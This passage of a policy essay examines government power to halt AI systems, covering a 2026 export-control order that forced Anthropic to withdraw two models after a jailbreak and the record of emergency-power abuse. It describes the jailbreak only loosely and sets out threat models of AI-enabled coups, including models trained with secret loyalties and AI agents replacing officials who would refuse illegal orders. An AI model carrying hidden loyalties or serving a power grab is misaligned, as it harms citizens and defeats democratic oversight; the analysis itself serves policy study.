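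These laws account for most of the seven instruments in the survey with binding rules on stopping. The only American one is a California law on labeling AI-generated content. If a business that licenses an AI system disables its labels, the provider must revoke that business's license within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but none sets out how to stop a model already in use. No instrument in the survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again, so officials may lack details they need even when a law has been passed in advance.

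### What American officials have now

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to halt training and shut down the model and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider the disruption it could cause to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 1047 dealt with developers' own ability to shut down their models, and Perez identifies the House bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running system.

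Newsom's November 2026 recommendation would give California that kind of authority too. Congress has not settled how far federal AI law should displace state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps stronger state laws. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that federal standards should be a minimum. If states could also order shutdowns, a governor could act when a president refused to, but companies might receive conflicting orders, and more officials would have a power they could abuse.

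Neither of the two main federal measures of 2026 gives officials the power to stop a dangerous AI system. The June executive order on AI security provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government early access to their models. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and it does not specify who may order a halt. In September, the president and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. It recommends internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but has no provision for stopping a system. A federal official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would still have to find an older law that could be made to apply, as the Commerce Department did a week after the president signed the June order.

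## The forced withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models that customers were already using, although Congress had passed no statute for that purpose. The episode is the best test so far of the fourth premise in the case for fast authority, that powers written in advance work better than powers officials improvise during a crisis.

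### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model open to the general public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its requests and answers and blocked those that looked dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for defending computer systems against attack.

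Officials soon learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a *jailbreak*, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained the text, which News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces in part. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a license before transferring either model to another country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a later legal complaint that TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes.

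Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, possibly because officials trusted the listed users more than Fable 5's filters. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Perez notes that officials reopened access in stages and in response to evidence.

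### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports his account that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort. An administration official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), adding that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If a model can find software flaws faster than agencies can repair them, even a short suspension of access may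 prevent real damage.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The results it had reviewed were a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with such a flaw would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

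After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on other code, which officials had to judge on June 12. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any of the model's unusual hacking abilities, though it had a commercial interest in the model. It also says that researchers at the AI testing center of the Commerce Department, which shut the model down, examined both the old and the new safeguards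 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Even strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap, but the government has published no evidence of one.

Anthropic did not respond in either statement to the claim that it had refused an earlier request. Both sides could be telling the truth, since a company that considered a flaw trivial might well refuse to withdraw its best product over it.

The disagreement was harder to settle because AI companies and governments have no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's description of Amazon's technique implies a low score on the first measure, while Sacks's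 implies a high one. Investigators can check much of this by giving other models the same task. Anthropic said it had made a version of that comparison by the evening of the order, so officials could probably have made one before they sent the letter.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration over its attempt to insist on limits to the military's use of its models. In February and March, the president and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. Judges have disagreed about those measures. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record supporting them "slim". A divided appeals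 court in Washington, D.C., found the Pentagon justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

Critics suspected that the June order was another punishment. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, but the government left that model alone. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials.

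Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that the action against Anthropic was the start of a general policy rather than a special case. OpenAI's restriction weakens the charge of favoritism, but the government still treated the two companies differently. OpenAI agreed to hold back a product before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw one after launch under threat of prosecution. The government could explain the difference by Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate, but that would not explain why it never restricted GPT-5.5.

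The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, objects mainly to the secrecy and to the president's record of retaliation. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials would have treated another company's model the same way.

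### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security can confidentially tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

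One provision that Lutnick cited fits the order badly. It concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The order applied to citizens of every foreign country unless they were lawful US residents, and Lutnick did not identify a military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That description fits a powerful AI model better, but the government would still have to show that letting someone use the model counts as exporting it.

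Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Model weights are the clearest example of AI technology that could be exported this way, so the rule could plausibly cover foreign employees who work with them directly. But ordinary users never receive the weights, because the model stays on the company's servers and only its answers to their prompts are sent back.

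The bureau's past practice suggests that such use is not an export. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that members did not think existing law clearly covered it.

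The government could reply that access to an AI model gives away more than access to ordinary software. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way, so it cannot easily dismiss the danger. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, though it is laborious, and the regulations do not treat that possibility as a release.

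Under a different theory that Rozenshtein considers, an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. This theory would support an order to block such answers, but it would support cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch those answers. The legality of the whole order might therefore depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

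### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a small American company that makes software for litigators, sued on June 23 and asked for a preliminary injunction. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later the government withdrew the order, and Legion dropped the case before any judge decided whether the order was lawful.

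Legion's chief executive described the effects in the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), sworn testimony for a later case. Rothrock learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of four large projects. If Legion had already launched a product that depended on the model, the order would have taken the product offline, perhaps while customers were facing court deadlines. The order had no expiry date and gave customers no way to ask for access back. All of Legion's developers except Rothrock work in Canada, so the company would have lost most of its access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

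Shortly before the order, an analysis in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to license AI models without plausible support in a statute. Lutnick cited a statute, and the order ended before a judge had to decide whether it applied. The government could therefore issue the same kind of order again with no ruling against it.

### Licensing without a licensing law

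Under the voluntary framework in the June executive order, the government would get up to 30 days of exclusive access to a powerful model before release, and selected "trusted partners" would get access before the general public. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to an analysis in Lawfare, some critics of that draft feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

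After June 12, companies had reason to doubt how voluntary the framework was. OpenAI accepted the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 but objected to making such vetting "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a supposedly voluntary program had in practice become an involuntary approval system.

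The White House disputes that description. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. But CNBC's report cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing which organizations could use the newest models. The report appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves.

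The administration finished the framework around the start of August and declined to publish it. One official said that just because a document is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from press reports, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects in support of a lawsuit to obtain the text. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the 30-day review. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use.

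The framework reportedly leaves out models with openly available weights. That is a strange omission for a system meant to prevent dangerous releases, since a developer cannot take back such a model once it is released.

By October 13, basic questions about the arrangement still had no public answer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who may see its terms and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had argued earlier, for the Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licensing system, but that the June order served as an implicit threat to any company that might refuse the next request. Conner also warned that officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuse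 it to the other. In early November the administration was still withholding information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

"Licensing" overstates how formal the system is, since no known rule penalizes a company for releasing a model without approval. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products in an evening may seek approval anyway.

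### Improvised and pre-written authority

Opponents of new emergency powers can point out that the government shut down two models worldwide in one evening under laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. Most legislative votes to create new powers have taken longer. The speed of the shutdown suggests that officials are less helpless than supporters of granting powers in advance fear.

But the order succeeded under favorable conditions, because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed the order despite disputing it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving domestic users, including dangerous ones. If an AI system escaped onto other American computers and no foreigner had access to it, there might be no export that required a license. Export controls are therefore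 a poor substitute for the power to stop a system outside human control.

They were also broader than the problem required. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models weakened allied countries' cyber defenses. Two weeks later the government settled on a narrower solution, with Mythos 5 available to approved defenders and a new filter for Fable 5. A law written in advance could have let officials keep vetted defenders' access from the first evening while Anthropic worked on the filter.

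The improvised order also gave the government leverage over matters beyond the jailbreak. When Lutnick eased the restrictions, he noted in his letter Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to dedicate staff and computing to government testing. Some of this continued existing cooperation, and it may well improve safety. But Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse while its most advanced products were offline until further notice.

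The order's lack of safeguards is the best argument for defining emergency authority in advance. The government published no finding of danger and no standard for when it would impose or lift an order, and no independent body reviewed the decision while the order was in force. Lutnick saved no meaningful time by omitting an expiry date or a way for customers to seek an exception. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it uses a transparent and fair process set by statute. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

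A statute alone would not have prevented the improvisation. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered a jailbreak that had caused no harm, and officials could have turned to export law anyway. To keep officials from avoiding a new law's limits with another export letter, Congress would have to make that law the only basis for a forced shutdown, or attach the same conditions to every older power that officials might use for one. The Center for American Progress proposes disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whatever authority the president cites.

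## How emergency powers are abused, and what power over AI adds

The fifth premise in the case for fast authority is that safeguards can keep the danger of abuse below the danger the power averts. Whether this is true depends on how officials abuse emergency powers, how often, and how much more damage they could do with power over AI.

### Four forms of abuse

An official abuses an emergency power by knowingly using it for something other than the emergency at hand. An honest mistake is not abuse, though it can do as much harm. Abuse takes four main forms, and governments often combine them.

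One abuse is to declare an emergency on a pretext. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, he blamed "anti-state forces" and complained about the opposition's impeachments, its budget cuts and supposed election fraud. The Constitutional Court found that none of this amounted to a crisis that required soldiers, and that Yoon had used soldiers to win a political fight with the National Assembly.

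Officials can also stretch a power beyond its purpose during a real emergency. After September 11, the US Congress passed a law to protect military personnel with student loans. In 2022 the Biden administration used that law and the COVID-19 emergency to justify canceling up to $20,000 of debt per borrower, at an estimated cost of $469 billion to $519 billion. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed only smaller changes. The Heritage Foundation says the emergency was arguably also a pretext, because Biden had promised debt relief as a candidate and turned to emergency powers after failing to persuade Congress.

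A government may keep a power after the crisis that justified it. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* recounts. The government gave up that authority in June but declared a new state of danger in November. In May 2022, days before the pandemic emergency was due to end, it declared another because of the war in neighboring Ukraine.

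Finally, officials can use a power selectively against opponents. Turkey faced a real coup attempt in July 2016, and President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the government then jailed more than 40,000 people, fired more than 140,000 and closed 1,500 civil groups. Some of those people may well have helped the plotters, but the government also arrested journalists and shut down independent newspapers and broadcasters. India's government has used formal emergency powers particularly in opposition-governed states, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

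A stricter trigger for emergency powers might have stopped Yoon, but it would not have helped in Turkey or Hungary, where something serious had happened. The governments there abused their powers through what they did with them and how long they kept them.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

These four cases show that abuse happens, but one could find four bad examples of almost any kind of law. Political scientists have therefore looked for a pattern across many countries.

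In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They matched records of declared emergencies with democracy ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that surveys more than 3,000 experts. By those ratings, a democracy declined substantially or broke down in 54 cases. After accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The 2020 edition, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the estimate to 75 percent.

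The pair also reported that when a significant decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy collapsed 86 percent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that the emergency made collapse more likely, because declines without an emergency may often end the same way.

The main difficulty is selection, because a country in trouble is more likely both to have an emergency and to lose its democracy. A made-up example shows how large the resulting error can be. It covers 1,000 years of democratic government, counting each country's years separately. In 200 of them the country is in serious trouble and has a 4 percent chance of democratic decline. In the other 800 it is calm and the chance is 1 percent. Governments declare emergencies in 80 of the troubled years and 80 of the calm ones, and the emergencies have no effect on the chance of decline.

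| | Years | Expected declines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an emergency | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Without an emergency | 840 | 12 | 1.4% |

Decline is 75 percent more likely in the emergency years, exactly as in the 2020 study, although the emergencies did no harm.

Lührmann and Rooney's statistical controls remove some of this problem, but they cannot account for trouble that nobody measured. There is evidence that such trouble matters. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil when the country is also in an economic crisis. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever because they think it may be a symptom of a sick democracy and also make it sicker.

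The dissertation *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examines the emergency provisions of all democracies since 1816 to test whether stronger powers make international conflict more likely. To separate the effect of the powers from that of the troubles that prompt them, it uses differences in how detailed constitutions are, assuming that detail affects conflict only through the powers a leader ends up with. It found clear evidence that emergency powers give leaders a reason to stir up conflict. The assumption is debatable, since countries with detailed constitutions may differ in other ways too, but the result fits Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

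Studying natural disasters also avoids the selection problem, because a government cannot cause an earthquake to gain power. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, examined disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and which powers it gained, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared deaths, adjusting for the number of people affected.

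Countries that gave their governments more emergency power lost more lives in disasters, although these powers are meant to save lives. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power.

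The study found the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency. This does not fit well with the explanation that officials abused the declared powers, because one would then expect a larger effect when those powers were in force. Perhaps countries with generous emergency clauses also tend to have less accountable governments, which handle disasters badly under any law. The study still seriously challenges the assumption that more power produces a better response. It is less relevant to a narrow power to switch off a machine, because the clause that mattered most let governments suspend people's rights.

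Legal limits do not always hold. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) found that 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, were unconstitutional. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Governments may ignore the extra requirement because it is an obstacle, or the requirement may simply add one more way for a declaration to break the rules.

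Together, the studies suggest that broad emergency powers often accompany democratic decline and probably contribute to some of it. But nobody can use these percentages to calculate the chance that a particular AI statute will lead to abuse.

### The American record

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency gains access to 137 statutory powers, by Goitein's count. Nearly 100 of them have no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). The powers need not relate to the emergency. *What the President Could Do If He Declares a State of Emergency* (Brennan Center, 2018) gives the example of a president who declares an emergency over a crop blight and then lets the secretary of transportation requisition private ships.

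A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a signature. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation counted 41 emergencies in force, ten of them more than 20 years old. President Carter declared the oldest, which concerns Iran, in November 1979, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that another Iranian emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, but presidents have kept renewing it since. Congress was supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, but it ignored this duty for more than 40 years.

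Governments can more easily stretch emergency powers beyond their original purpose when an emergency lasts a long time. The US government was still using President Truman's 1950 emergency over the Korean War to help it fight in Vietnam. George W. Bush used the emergency declared after September 11 to call up hundreds of thousands of reservists and National Guard members for the war in Iraq, which had nothing to do with those attacks.

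The duration of an emergency is a poor measure of abuse. Most of the long-running emergencies support economic sanctions against foreign governments or groups, which Congress has willingly let presidents manage. Outside sanctions, presidents declared only five emergencies before 2019, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Goitein, one of the system's leading critics, found "surprisingly little abuse" of these statutory powers until recent years. Presidents have never used most of these powers. The worst abuses of the 20th century and the years after 2001, such as the internment of Japanese Americans and the torture of detainees, rested on powers that presidents claimed under the Constitution.

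The statutes could still badly harm individuals. Two months after September 11, the Treasury Department wrongly decided that Garad Jama, a Somali-born American who ran a money-transfer business, was financing terrorism. It closed his office and froze his bank account. Jama had to sue before the government would let him work as a grocery cashier, and by the time it admitted its mistake he had lost the business. This was apparently an honest error, but an official acting in bad faith could have used the same procedure.

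The general restraint ended with Trump's border-wall emergency in 2019. Trump said there was no hurry: "I didn't need to do this." In his second term, emergency declarations became a routine way to make policy. Presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine in his first eight months back in office. The Associated Press's *The 911 presidency* (2025) found that 30 of his first 150 executive orders cited an emergency power.

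Diamond counted the orders and proclamations that mentioned an emergency, excluding orders under the main sanctions law. In one year, Trump issued about as many as any other recent president had in four or eight. This method is crude and misses some important actions, such as the deployment of the National Guard to several cities, but the increase is too large to be just a product of the method.

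Diamond's main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office, citing inadequate production. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews. Meanwhile, the administration was obstructing new wind projects, which is hard to explain if it feared a shortage.

Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's emergency tariffs by arguing that foreign governments were threatening to cut off critical supplies such as pharmaceutical ingredients, which he called "by definition, a national emergency". Dependence on foreign medicine could be dangerous, but it developed over decades, so Congress had time to address it. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026.

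The earlier restraint is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only six presidents served full terms under the Act before Trump. If each independently had a one-in-five chance of seriously abusing it, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that none of them did (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A legislature writing an AI statute has to consider every future official who will hold the power, including ones much less scrupulous than the current one.

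### More crises, and more reach in each one

The American record complicates Rozenshtein's claim that the rarity of emergencies kept presidential power in bounds. For decades, declared emergencies have been common and long-lasting, yet presidents left most of their emergency powers unused, so something besides rarity must have held them back. The claim is more convincing if it is about grave crises. Attacks on the scale of September 11, which frighten the public and make judges reluctant to interfere, have been rare.

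AI may produce more emergencies. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that as models get better at hacking, a smaller group with less expertise can disrupt important digital systems at a chosen moment. That would lead to more real attacks, and it would also make it easier for an official to stage one and have real damage to show the public.

Rozenshtein expects AI to expand presidential power in several ways, including through emergency powers. Three others explain why each emergency could have wider effects.

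AI makes it possible to enforce every law against everyone. Congress has passed thousands of criminal statutes, often with harsh penalties, assuming that prosecutors would pursue only the serious cases because they lacked the staff for the rest. A system that found every visa overstay and prepared an order against each person would remove that limit without any change in the law. Rozenshtein notes that in one military program for analyzing video, 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000.

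AI also lets a government fill public debate with messages tailored to each reader, at almost no cost. In national security, AI creates what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". Even engineers cannot fully explain why a model reached a decision, and classification keeps outsiders from learning what the engineers do know.

Rozenshtein stressed in an October 2025 lecture that none of this requires AI smarter than people. He argued that tools that already existed, or were a few years away, would be enough. But the government would need to have the AI and use it, and a power to shut systems down does not give the government AI to use.

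### When nobody has to agree

After Trump lost the 2020 election, allies urged him to use emergency powers to stay in office. At least one proposed seizing voting machines under the sanctions law. Nobody knows for certain why he did not invoke these powers, but the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* suggests that opposition from the acting defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may have been one reason. In Seoul in 2024, soldiers and police helped defeat martial law by carrying out their orders halfheartedly.

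In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on the abuse of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and they can limit what the dictator does by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems built to obey one person. A coup would then need very few human supporters, and a general strike afterward would achieve little.

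Emergencies weaken scrutiny. Legislators, courts and the press would normally examine any plan to put AI systems under a president's direct control, but during a war, a pandemic or a wave of unrest, a president might deploy such systems quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. In one scenario in the report, a head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new government agency and gains sole access to its best systems. The leader uses these to help win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents. The leader then uses them to attack the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

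Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about AI systems with secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company might train its models to serve the executive while appearing to serve everyone else. Later models, designed by the earlier ones, could inherit the loyalty and be deployed in the army.

The argument depends on whether an AI system would refuse an illegal order, as a good official might. Developers could train it to, and Davidson and his coauthors recommend doing so. But the hard cases are those where the law is disputed. If a president says an order is legal and a court says it is not, someone must have decided in advance which of them the system obeys. A system may also have too little information to recognize that it is helping with a coup, especially if each task looks harmless.

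Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the evidence is a chain of plausible steps. The full version assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can replace soldiers. Since 2025, AI has come much closer to the first condition than to the second. A milder version needs no robots, because software alone could replace a tax official who would have refused to audit the president's critics.

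### One incident under two powers

It matters whether an emergency power lets its holder stop AI systems or direct them. Suppose a legislature will vote in three weeks on whether to remove a president, and an AI agent breaks into a water utility's billing system. The incident is real but minor, and the agent's developer contains it the same day.

The president uses stopping power to order the developer to suspend all its models during a security review. The legislature's investigators rely on those models, and so do two newspapers that have been reporting on the president. The president's own staff use a competitor's models, which keep running. The investigators have just received 400,000 pages of records, which AI could have searched in a day or two. If 20 people each read 500 pages a day, reading them all will take 40 working days, and the investigators have 15 before the vote. After the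 vote fails, the president lifts the order.

The president took an ability away from other people when they needed it, without gaining a new one. How much this hurts them depends on how easily they can switch to another model. The investigators might buy access to another company's models within hours, or run a model with openly available weights on their own computers. An order that covered every major developer would make switching harder. Such an order would be even worse if officials could exempt a list of approved users, as they did for Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the president could then let friends keep tools that critics had lost.

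With directing power, the president instead takes over the developer's models and computing capacity, supposedly to defend the country's water systems. Some agents do that work, but others check the tax records of a million people who have donated to the opposition or to independent news organizations. A hundred human auditors, each checking two files a day, would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. Ten thousand agents, each checking 20 a day, finish in five days. The agents don't need to invent violations, because many honest people make small mistakes on their tax returns. The government sends notices to the donors but not to its own supporters.

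No auditor had a chance to object. The agents watching the network for attacks can also read the investigators' messages, and the president still has that information after the takeover ends. The power to direct AI therefore gives its holder a new and lasting advantage, while the power to stop it mostly weakens others while the order is in force.

Section 706 of the US Communications Act, as Congress amended it in 1942, lets a president who proclaims a threat of war shut down or take control of "any facility or station for wire communication". No president has used this power since World War II. Some officials have argued that it covers the internet, though a court might disagree. If a statute meant to let the government stop AI systems were worded as loosely, it could also let the government run them.

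The two powers are also more dangerous together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that if everyone had access to the most capable AI, rival groups could check one another. A president who could shut down other people's systems and take over the best one would remove that check.

But denying the government any power to stop AI systems is also risky. *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. If an executive tried to seize power using a company's AI systems, a government that could order the company's suppliers to cut off those systems might be able to prevent it.

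### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics of the abuse argument can accept every case above and still doubt that a new AI power would make much difference. Emergencies rarely end in dictatorship, and 99 governments declared one in the spring of 2020 alone. Emergency law may not even be the main route by which a crisis damages a democracy. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does more damage through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and through populist politics than through emergency powers. This should reassure people who worry about a power to suspend an AI model, but it is much less reassuring about directing power, which could supply the repressive apparatus.

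Another reply is that a leader who means to break the law doesn't need a statute. Goitein documents Trump claiming emergency powers that do not exist, and presidents already have 137 emergency powers. On this view, a narrow power to halt AI would help in a real emergency and give a would-be autocrat almost nothing new.

Legality affects who obeys, which weakens this reply. Soldiers, civil servants and company lawyers are more likely to resist an order with no legal basis than one with a plausible basis. Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving a letter that cited a statute, though it disagreed with the decision. That readiness to comply makes a statute useful in an emergency, but a dishonest official would also benefit from it.

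Skeptics can also point out that AI helps the people who watch the government. Journalists can search records faster, and legislators with small staffs can examine a budget or a classified program more thoroughly. In the scenario above, the president wanted the investigators' models switched off for this reason. AI protects against abuse in this way as long as critics can choose among several suppliers and the government cannot cut off their access to all of them at once.

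The skeptics' case is therefore fairly strong for a power that can only stop the system that caused the incident and leaves its users free to switch to another, but weak for a power to take systems over. A legislature could grant the power to stop systems without the power to take them over, and none of the AI incidents of 2026 required a government to run the AI itself.

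## Whether speed and safeguards have to conflict

The fifth premise in the case for fast authority is true only if there are safeguards that limit abuse and still let the government act in time. Many people on both sides assume that every safeguard delays the response and that acting faster always reduces liberty. If they are right, a legislature can only choose how much liberty to trade for speed. Legal scholars debated this assumption for years after September 11, mostly in the context of presidential power and terrorism.

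### The trade-off thesis

In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) used the assumption of a conflict to argue for leaving emergencies largely to the executive. A government with a wasteful policy can switch to one that provides more security and more liberty. Once it has made all such improvements, it has reached what Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, calls the security–liberty frontier, where more of either means less of the other.

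The argument holds only if governments are already at or near that frontier. According to a critical review from the Brennan Center, the two law professors doubt that the United States has any "slack" left, meaning ways to become safer without giving up liberty. So someone must decide how much liberty to give up, and they want the executive to do it because it knows more and can act faster. They accept that the executive makes mistakes, but they think it makes them no more often in a crisis than at other times, whereas judges do worse in a crisis. According to the blog post *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, they think judges and legislators who try to correct the executive are unlikely, on average, to improve matters.

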